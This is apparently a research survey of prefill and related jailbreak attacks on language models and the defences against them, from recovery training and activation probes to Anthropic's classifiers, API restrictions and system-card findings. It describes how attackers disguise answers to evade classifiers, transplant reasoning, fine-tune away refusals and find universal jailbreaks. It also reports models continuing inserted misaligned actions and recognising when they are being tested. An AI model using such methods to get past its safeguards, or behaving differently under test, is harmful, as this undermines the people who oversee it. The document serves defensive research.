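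Defences that leave a model's weights unchanged can also have side effects. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) added sample exchanges to the prompt in which the assistant starts to agree, then turns back with a word such as "however". On Vicuna-13B, these cut the success rate of a six-token prefill from 90.4% to 4.6%, judged by the absence of refusal phrases. Examples of plain refusals left it at 91.0%, so the improvement came from demonstrating the turn back. But most of the models also began to refuse harmless requests, and larger models were no less prone to this.

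The table lists the four training methods. The figures come from different models, requests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Training target | Tests | Gain | Loss of usefulness | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Refusal after up to 100 harmful tokens | Prefill, automated search and sampling on Llama 2 | 40-token prefill: 57.0% to 4.5% | Preferred answers: 51.8% to 49.5% | Harmful text later in the reply; harmful fine-tuning |
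| Circuit breakers | Different activations during harmful text | Nine attacks on two models | Prefill on Llama 3: 84.9% to 3.3% | Harmless refusals: 2.2% to 6.2%, and far more in a later version | Little effect on some models at default settings |
| Rank matching | Less attention to a harmful opening | Attack on lower-ranked tokens, three models | Harm score up to 4.7 times better | — | Gain smaller in some tests |
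| INSEP | Overlap along the refusal direction, and refusal after varied openings | Four weight edits and prefill, eight models | Prefill harm score: 0.339 to 0.036 | Harmless refusals: 6.1% to 10.5% | Harmful fine-tuning |

### A general skill or a new weak point

Training a model to recover from harmful openings also makes it safer on ordinary harmful requests, at least for reasoning models, which suggests that it learns more than to distrust particular openings. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, a model trained to recover from unsafe reasoning started out behind a conventionally trained one on ordinary harmful prompts but eventually overtook it. Training with safe openings worked less well than training with no supplied openings. The benefit seems to come from having to change course, as in Xue's experiment.

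Even so, these defences help less as the test becomes less like the training. After training with harmful openings, Lyu's Llama 2 model was several times more vulnerable to a harmful passage placed later in the reply than to one at the start. Circuit breakers trained on one category of harm protected best against that category and less well against dissimilar ones. The sample exchanges that worked well on Vicuna-13B lowered the attack success rate only from 78.0% to 61.8% on a broader set of requests.

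Averages can also hide models that gain very little protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that does not train on prefills, and reported that it cut the average success rate of prefill attacks on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or lower on three of those models, so the other two must have averaged at least 46% if each model counts equally. The paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed at prefills.

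There is similar reason for caution about INSEP's low prefill score, because the openings used to test it, though new to the model, were short and formulaic. Struppek and colleagues had found other kinds of opening far more effective, and nobody knows how INSEP would perform against those.

Lyu and colleagues propose a training method that searches for a model's weak points. It inserts harmful passages at random rather than fixed places in a refusal, finds the one after which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. The method improved resistance to passages inserted later in a reply and remained competitive against prefills. It is a first approximation because a random search can miss the worst case.

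The evidence so far suggests that practice at turning back after a harmful start teaches models a skill that extends somewhat beyond the training examples. This is useful because it makes the easiest attacks less likely to work, but every method tested widely enough has still failed in some other way.

### What survives further training

Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model. Qi's team trained the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights. Recovery training made the model's refusals more durable when the new data were harmless, which matters because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. Training on harmful data still removed them, though in several cases less completely.

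INSEP did no better against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps, the protected 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the unprotected one. Models with the other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of their main ranking because it undid every defence about equally.

Safeguards designed specifically against harmful fine-tuning have a poor record too. *TamperBench* (2026) tested them systematically and found the current ones largely unsuccessful. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes two prominent defences that seemed durable until researchers repeated the attacks with different random seeds or training settings. The attacker decides how long to train, so a defence that withstands a short attack may fail against a longer one.

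These safeguards also do not remove knowledge from the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to train the model on anything new, because a prefill or a weight edit can draw out knowledge it already has. The paper recommends testing every fine-tuning defence against both attacks.

Safety training can hold up better when the developer controls how the model is later fine-tuned. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers, and for this setting Qi's team designed an objective that restricts changes to the first five tokens of a reply much more than changes to later ones. With the same kind of harmful data, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned most of what customers would want, though it scored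 37.4% on a mathematics task instead of 41.7%. A company can impose this objective on customers who use its computers, but not on people who download the weights and fine-tune the model themselves.

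## Defences that act while the model is answering

Developers can also intervene while a model is writing, without changing its weights. Software running alongside the model can check the answer every few words and stop it if it has become harmful, or change the model's activations so that the model refuses partway through. These defences don't depend on the model refusing in its first few words.

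### Starting the turn again

Recovery training, which teaches a model to refuse even after a harmful start, works best on openings about as long as those in the training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer ones. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various points up to 2,500 tokens, used the openings as prefills for other models, and searched each model's next 50 tokens for a refusal.

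An opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on a standard set of requests. Models with recovery training did better at first, but after 500 tokens they refused about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers classed as deeply trained, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens and no more than about 15% with the longest openings. Yang and colleagues later saw similar weakening in Llama 3.1 after recovery training, with a short prefill succeeding on 0.3% of requests and a 500-token one on 60.1%. The increase was much smaller on Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.3% to 6.7%, so the effect of length depends on the model.

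In the remedy from *Any-Depth Alignment*, the software copies the unfinished conversation at regular intervals, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

This makes shallow alignment useful to the defender. Safety training has taught the model to refuse immediately after the marker, so inserting the marker again makes a refusal likely there too. The model also has more evidence of harm than it did at the start, because the text before the marker now includes part of a harmful answer. Activations measured at the marker overlapped for harmful and harmless conversations just after the request but separated as the answer grew, while those measured at the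 last word of the answer became harder to tell apart. In a Gemma 2 model, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage but became active at the inserted marker.

A faster version generates no extra text. It inserts the marker and passes the activations there to a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless conversations. The probe caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens, on all nine open-weight models shown. The version that generates text depends more on the model's own safety training. It exceeded 95% on most well-trained models but did worse on a DeepSeek model. Outsiders can't read Claude's activations, so the researchers imitated the text-generating version by adding an extra assistant turn through Anthropic's API. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to at least 90%.

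The probe's near-perfect score may slightly overstate its performance, because the harmful answers in its training data also came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply. In a more independent test, Yang's team used a different model to write the 500-token openings. With the probe in place, the attack success rate stayed below 9% on all four models tested.

It is less clear how often the probe stops harmless answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that, on a Gemma 2 model, it flagged 0.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking questions in XSTest. Yang's team, who had to train their own probes for two newer models, measured refusal rates of 60.4% on Gemma 4 and 40.8% on Qwen3.5-4B. But a second automated judge put these rates at 12.8% and 4.8%, not far above those of the undefended models. Anyone adopting the method would need to measure false alarms on their own model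 and read some of the stopped answers.

Each check by the probe takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, however long the answer is. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token answer.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Yang and colleagues' defence, J-Anchor, changes the model's activations instead of stopping the answer. It uses a tool that translates activations into the words they make more likely. The researchers found the directions in the activations that correspond to a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a list of harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They scored a model's position along these directions in standard deviations above the average for harmless conversations.

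Yang and colleagues tracked the refusal and harm scores through 572 prefill attacks on Llama 3.1. In the 383 attacks that succeeded, the refusal score fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the prefill and averaged 0.23 while the model wrote its answer. In the attacks that failed, it averaged 1.58 during the answer. The harm score in the successful attacks fell only from 1.55 to 1.30 during the prefill and averaged 1.15 during the answer. They use the term "refusal-state erosion" for this loss of the refusal signal while the harm signal persists.

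J-Anchor takes its reference point from just before the prefill, at the token that names the assistant as the speaker. If the refusal and harm scores there are both low, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise it sets a target for refusal:

$$z^{\star} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}})$$

The two scores on the right are recorded before the prefill, and ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. As the model reads the prefill, the software compares the current refusal score with the target and adds to the activations to make up any shortfall. While the model writes, the software does this only when the refusal score drops below its original level.

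Because ρ is greater than 1, J-Anchor restores more than the prefill removed. On Llama 3.1, where ρ is 3, a harm score of 3.8 before the prefill gives a refusal target of at least 11.4. Including the harm score also gives a high target to requests that the model recognises as harmful but has only a weak tendency to refuse. Without the harm score, the success rate of 500-token prefills on Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0% to 20.8%.

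The table shows attack success rates on one set of harmful requests and refusal rates on XSTest. In each cell, the first figure is for the undefended model and the second is for the model with J-Anchor.

| Model | Short prefill succeeds | 500-token prefill succeeds | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
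| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

J-Anchor had little effect on models' mathematics scores. No model lost more than three percentage points on two standard tests, scored by an automated judge. This depended on not applying the correction to ordinary requests. When the researchers applied it to every request, Qwen3.5-4B's score on the harder test fell from 87% to 43%.

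As a control, they applied the same kind of correction along random directions. Short prefills still succeeded 34.5% to 49.5% of the time on three of the models, so the refusal directions evidently matter. But on Gemma 4, random corrections worked almost as well as J-Anchor, which suggests that almost any large disturbance was enough to stop that model's harmful answers.

The initial check is also a weak point. In 100 gradually escalating conversations with Qwen3.5-4B, each ending in a 500-token prefill, the check turned J-Anchor on in 84, and only one of those produced a harmful answer. J-Anchor stayed off in the other 16, and 13 of those produced harmful answers. All four models tested are small. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the two Qwen models, so the results don't show how J-Anchor would handle a prefill placed in a model's reasoning.

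### Judging the answer with a separate classifier

A classifier that reads the answer estimates the probability $p(\text{harmful} \mid y_{\le t})$ that the answer will be harmful, given its first *t* tokens, and the service stops the answer when that estimate passes a threshold. Because the classifier judges the text rather than continuing it, dangerous instructions look much the same to it whether or not an attacker wrote the start of the answer. It still has to recognise the instructions as dangerous, so attackers have a reason to disguise the answer.

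*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Anthropic. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions disguised with known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to score answers token by token. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

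They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

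A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was far more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. These figures and the human red-team results come from different versions, so they don't show that a single system was both hard to break and convenient to use.

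Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with Claude. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak.

### Cheaper classifiers that see both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the first classifier missed it, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent when read without the prompt. Such disguises make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. Because the size of the loss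 varied so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

They therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running it on all traffic took a lot of compute, so the final system first used a linear probe on activations that Claude computes anyway. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

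The probe has to avoid reacting to a single suspicious word. During training, the researchers averaged its raw scores $z$ over 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Training was also complicated by harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings that came before harmful text. The researchers gave most of the weight to the points where the probe's score was highest, which let it score a harmless opening as harmless. Unlike the probe in *Any-Depth Alignment*, this one reads the answer's own tokens and needs no inserted marker. It still works well, probably because it combines every layer of the model and many tokens, whereas the earlier researchers had compared single tokens in single layers.

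Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
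| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as running the exchange classifier on everything. The researchers compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

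The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, we would expect between three and four vulnerabilities, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none if they turn up independently. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail, either for this system or for the version with a small classifier in place of the probe. However, experts outside the programme broke the classifier version with considerable effort and automated tools.

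All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers would screen for a prefill that asks for help with fraud, for instance, only if their constitution covered fraud. Anthropic later deployed classifiers with Claude Fable 5, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* still pays people who find universal jailbreaks against its deployed systems.

### Whether a model can tell that it did not write the opening

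None of these defences involves asking the model whether it wrote the words in its turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell. They used everyday choices, such as whether the model prefers independent or big-budget video games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They avoided harmful subjects because a model might reject a harmful passage without realising that someone else wrote it.

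The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They measured resistance, meaning that the model went back to its usual choice, and detection, meaning that it correctly said afterwards that the text was not its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the inserted text that argued against its preference, depending on where the text was. It never identified its own text as inserted. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the text inserted in its reasoning. Several other models did little better than chance.

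Detecting the inserted text often did not change the answer. When the text was at the start of the answer, the placement most like an ordinary prefill, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned it but still followed it in 28% of trials. In another 12%, the model returned to its own preference without identifying the text as inserted. Detection depended mainly on whether the text's style matched the model's own, and resistance mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

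Prefill awareness is therefore an unreliable defence. The models answered the question about authorship only after they had continued the text, and in a separate test of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pointed out replaced text without being asked. Warning models beforehand increased detection and resistance, but it also made them misidentify their own writing as inserted text more often. Such errors would be a nuisance on a service where customers use prefill for harmless purposes such as formatting.

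Prefill awareness may matter more for safety testing. Some tests insert a transcript in which the model has already begun to misbehave and measure whether it continues. If the model stops because it recognises the transcript as artificial, developers could overestimate how safe it is. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such transcripts, it disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of similar misbehaviour for comparison, so some answers may reflect disapproval of the content. In other tests, Claude noticed hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing them changed the results considerably. The researchers recommend that testers make inserted text more realistic and report separately whether the model detects it and whether the model resists it.

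The same problem could affect tests of prefill attacks. If a model resists an opening partly because the style is unfamiliar, openings that sound more like the model may succeed more often than those tested.

### Who controls the software

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the periodic checks, the activation corrections and the classifiers. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limit and recommends its method for services whose operator controls the software that runs the model. Any prefill awareness a model has is part of its weights, so users can't switch it off in the same way, but it is too unreliable to replace the other defences.

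Companies that host open-weight models for customers can use all of these defences, because they have access to the activations and their customers can only send text. Companies with closed models have the same control. A business that rents a model through someone else's API can't read the activations, but it can run its own classifier on the answers before showing them to its users.

These defences can also protect a school or company that runs a downloaded model for other people, because the users who might attempt a jailbreak don't control the software. The operator still has to make sure that a flagged answer stops in time. During Anthropic's first red-team programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

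## How developers responded across model generations

A company that serves its own model can stop accepting half-written replies, which is simpler than retraining the model or monitoring what it writes. Anthropic did this in 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The company also publishes a system card with each major model, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. Several of these cards contain findings on prefill, and they are the most detailed record of how one developer has handled the weakness from model to model.

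### Claude Opus 4: a partial repair

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, when customers could still start Claude's replies through the API. In several evaluations, Anthropic's testers had found that these prefills sometimes produced harmful behaviour. One internal evaluation, which tested only this attack, exposed a serious weakness in an early version of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic then applied "targeted mitigations", which left the model only slightly more vulnerable to the attack than earlier Claude models.

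A more capable model was therefore slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors, despite mitigations aimed at this problem. Anthropic described the change without giving success rates or details of the mitigations, so it is hard to tell whether the mitigations resembled the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.

In one transcript from the tests, Claude refuses a dangerous request and the simulated user becomes combative. The tester then supplies the start of Claude's next reply, in which it appears to change its mind, and Claude continues with several paragraphs of detailed advice. Anthropic attributed this to the model staying consistent with the supplied text, and later experiments on small open-weight models favoured the same explanation.

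In the company's many-shot test, the model complied about 25% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3 had. Anil and colleagues had found that safety training increases the number of examples an attack needs, but that larger models need fewer. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out over these generations.

Neither problem showed up in tests with plain requests. Across tens of thousands of harmful prompts, Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time.

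Anthropic called the two weaknesses concerning but argued that they did not undermine its most important protections, which do not depend on the model refusing. It had released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter safeguards and security controls defined in its own policy. These safeguards blocked every harmful response when testers reran the biology requests with them on. Anthropic's argument holds for the dangers the safeguards covered, but those were mainly biological. For other requests, such as those about fraud, the model's own refusal still mattered a great deal, so attacks that could undo it did too.

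### Withdrawing the unfinished reply

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic distinguishes two forms of the attack. In a "partial-turn" prefill, the user leaves the last assistant message unfinished and the model completes it. In a "full-turn" prefill, the user inserts complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, and the model writes a new one. Anthropic considers the partial version more powerful. According to a footnote, it is not generally available to outside users of Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. Anthropic gives no reason in the footnote, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal was a security measure.

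Outside customers can no longer write any part of the model's reply, so the model has to begin a harmful answer by itself. In the earlier invented example, this restriction would cut the rate of complete harmful answers from about 60% to 0.6% for the model least likely to stop partway through one, without any change to its weights.

An API that rejects unfinished replies makes it harder to give the model a bad start, but the model may still be just as likely to continue one. Customers can still insert finished assistant messages, as many-shot prompting does, or ask the model to open with particular words, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023. Claude models older than 4.6 still accept unfinished replies.

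Full-turn insertion is probably weaker because the software closes the invented message and opens a new assistant turn before the model writes anything. The model is most likely to refuse at the start of a turn, which is also why the defence in *Any-Depth Alignment* works.

#### What programmers lost

Most prefills had nothing to do with jailbreaks, and the programmers who wrote them had to find other methods. Many had started the model's reply with a curly bracket to get JSON. For this, Anthropic's guide *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends structured outputs or strict tool use. In both, the programmer supplies a schema that formally describes the fields and their types, and the service returns data that fit it. This is more dependable than an opening bracket, which only made well-formed data likely.

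Other uses of prefills have less exact substitutes. Programmers can ask Claude in the prompt to skip the introduction. A program can try to resume a reply that broke off by quoting the fragment in a user message and asking for the rest, but Claude may reword the fragment or start again. Role-play applications can no longer guarantee that each reply opens with a character's name. Programmers also can't use a prefill to get past an unnecessary refusal.

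Claude Opus 5.5 also rejects forced tool use, in which the programmer requires the model to call any tool or a specific one instead of replying in text. Programmers can now only leave the choice to the model or disable tools. This removes another way to dictate how a reply begins, though Anthropic lists it as a compatibility change and again gives no reason.

### Reasoning that customers cannot remove or transplant

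Blocking prefills in the final answer would be less effective if customers could switch off or replace the reasoning before it. In FAR.AI's February study, the gpt-oss models lost most of their resistance when researchers skipped or imitated that reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 lets customers turn reasoning off, except at the highest effort settings. On Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, a request to turn it off returns an error, and customers can only adjust the effort setting, which influences how much the model reasons. Even with reasoning always on, some replies may contain very little of it, because the model adapts the amount to the task.

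Anthropic also restricts what customers can do with reasoning that the model has written. In a long conversation, the customer's program sends back the earlier messages, including the blocks of reasoning, with each new request. A customer could therefore try to attach reasoning from one conversation to another.

Each block records which model produced it. Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 5 and many other Claude models, but not from any Fable or Mythos model. If a request contains a block the model can't read, the API drops that block before the request reaches the model.

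The API also checks whether the system prompt, tools or messages before the block have changed since the model wrote it. Suppose a customer asks a harmless chemistry question, then replaces it with a dangerous one and sends that back with the reasoning from the original answer. For accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, the API rejects the request unless the customer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed instead. For older accounts, it returns the error only if the customer has opted in.

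These checks protect only the reasoning in a conversation. They do not prevent many-shot prompting, because a history of invented exchanges can contain no reasoning for them to verify. Anthropic presents the checks in a guide to compatibility changes, not as a jailbreak defence, and the guide includes no measurements of their effect on attacks.

Customers also now see less of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed all of it except in extreme cases of harmful content. With Claude Opus 4, a smaller model summarised the longest passages, about 5% of the total, and developers could ask for the full text. Opus 5.5 returns an empty reasoning field by default and may decline requests to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer. Hiding the reasoning can limit harm when a model writes dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuses, as several did in the February study.

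These restrictions inconvenience ordinary applications that edit their own conversation history. A program that needs to change its instructions partway through a conversation has to add a new system message instead of rewriting the old one. If the program moves a conversation from Opus 5.5 to most other Claude models, the new model continues without the earlier reasoning.

### Newer Claude models did not steadily improve

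Most of Anthropic's 2026 findings on prefill come from automated audits, in which one AI model, the investigator, tries to get another to behave badly. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, simulate tools, insert assistant messages and rewind the conversation to try something else. A third model scores the result on many traits, from 1 (no concern) to 10.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic used two investigator models: Mythos 5 itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with its refusals largely removed. Anthropic expected the Opus version to be especially good at using harmful inserted text to elicit misuse. Each investigator worked from about 1,450 starting instructions, for a total of about 2,900 investigations per model tested.

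The audits measure "full-turn prefill susceptibility", or concerning behaviour after the investigator inserts harmful messages written as if the model had said them. Mythos 5 scored about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It was also more likely to continue misaligned actions that the inserted text presented as its own idea. The UK AI Security Institute found the same in its own tests. Anthropic did not regard the behaviour as entirely new or actively dangerous.

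Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model did slightly worse on prefill than Sonnet 4.6, but better on most other measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse.

| Model | Date of card | Prefill weakness | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early snapshot | May 2025 | Serious | — |
| Claude Opus 4, after mitigation | May 2025 | Slightly worse | Earlier Claude models |
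| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Worse | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About the same | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Slightly worse | Sonnet 4.6 |

The rows cover different kinds of test, so they can't be read as a single trend. The 2025 result concerned a reply that the tester had started, whereas the Mythos 5 score concerns complete messages inserted earlier. The judge assigns the Mythos 5 score only when the investigator chooses to insert text, so it also depends on the investigator. Anthropic warns that absolute scores reflect the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. Even so, Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and the Institute's agreed in direction.

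A model that recognises a test may also look safer than it is. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had been modest so far.

Anthropic has not explained why Mythos 5 got worse. It asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions, and it published the resulting review. The review listed prefill susceptibility among the regressions. According to the review, staff had expected some regressions as a likely result of decisions that improved Mythos 5 in other ways, but it did not identify those decisions.

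Other results suggest that Mythos 5 refuses less readily in general. It refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model. As a coding agent without extra safeguards, it refused 90.25% of malicious requests, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8, and completed 99.64% of sensitive but permitted ones, compared with 94.84%. A model that refuses less readily might also be less likely to stop an answer that has begun harmfully. Anthropic does not make this connection, and testing it would require an audit that varied only the strength of refusal training.

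Anthropic confirmed when it announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that they are the same underlying model, which presumably has the same weakness in both. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra classifiers that can block a request or pass it to another model. In a smaller audit with these safeguards on, Anthropic found Fable 5 less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 and other recent models.

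In September, Anthropic again used one model with two levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The earlier prefill scores rose and fell from one model to the next, so they don't show how Fable 5.2, released in November, would score.

### Why Anthropic still tests with prefill

An API restriction does not protect a model whose weights someone has stolen, because the thief could run the model without the restriction, just as anyone can with an open-weight model. Testing with prefills shows how much protection would remain in the weights.

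Prefills also let testers study rare situations. If a model started to misbehave in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 3,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 3% chance of including such a case. Testers can instead write the start of the misbehaviour and see whether the model continues it. This shows what the model does in that situation, but not how often the situation arises.

An agent can also reach such a situation without an attacker. If it takes a reckless step early in a long task, it then continues from text that includes that step. For the Mythos 5 audit, Anthropic included 86 scenarios that began with real sessions from internal use, which an automated screening process had selected as good opportunities for a model to subvert the company or its safety work. These scenarios test whether a model takes such an opportunity in a realistic setting. Restrictions on outside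 customers cannot ensure that it will not.

Prefill once helped expose a problem in the training data. While testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic started its reply with a tag that a published experiment had used to mark a model's private reasoning. The snapshot then referred to instructions to play down animal welfare, though it had been given none. The researchers concluded that it had learned this from about 150,000 public transcripts of the experiment, which had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Further training largely removed the behaviour.

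The investigator in these tests usually has to be a model without ordinary refusal training because, as Anthropic explained in 2025, other models would not readily write the harmful text to insert. At the time, Anthropic had 207 starting instructions for its audits, about a seventh as many as each investigator used for Mythos 5.

### Developers that cannot withdraw the feature

Developers who publish their models' weights can't disable prefill, because whoever runs a downloaded model also controls what input the software accepts. OpenAI therefore had to rely on training for gpt-oss. Its GPT-6 models are closed, so it can add safeguards outside the models themselves, as Anthropic does with Claude.

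DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights and also document prefill as a feature of their own APIs. Removing prefill from the APIs would protect the hosted services from this attack, but not the downloaded copies. Even the hosted services would remain vulnerable if other attacks still worked, as they did when Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, a change that affects downloaded copies as well.

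Google and xAI run Gemini and Grok on their own servers and, like Anthropic, can put filters around them. Developers' own documents are a poor basis for comparing such safeguards. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that companies have described their protections in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. Anthropic's findings on prefill likewise show that Mythos 5 was weaker than Opus 4.8, but not whether either was weaker than Gemini.

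### What it costs to break a closed model

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, applies the same attacks to every model it covers. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attacker who finds one can reuse it across requests. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components and used software to recombine them. They also estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak this way.

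| Model | Universal jailbreak | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Found | $58 for one that worked in every area, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Found | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The last two figures are lower limits that depend on how long the researchers searched. In the test described earlier, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks were universal against Grok and 18 against Gemini. At those rates, an attacker would expect to try about 16 before finding one for Grok and about 56 for Gemini. None were universal against the other two models. If the true share of universal jailbreaks is *p*, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent draws is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore can't rule out that one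 in every few hundred such jailbreaks is universal against those two models.

FAR.AI also cautions that its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its tools, not what one would sell for. The figures assume a low-effort attacker, and on some models expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The researchers held some attacks back. FAR.AI does not count a technique as universal if it works on half of the requests in an area, though such a technique could still be very useful to someone with a single question.

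Fable 5 scored well on the leaderboard even though it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic found more vulnerable to inserted text than other recent Claude models. The safeguards around Fable 5, including its classifiers, probably explain much of this result. The leaderboard scores the whole system, so it can't show how much each layer contributes. A developer could score well while its model's own refusals were getting worse, which is a good reason for companies to keep publishing tests of the model without its safeguards.

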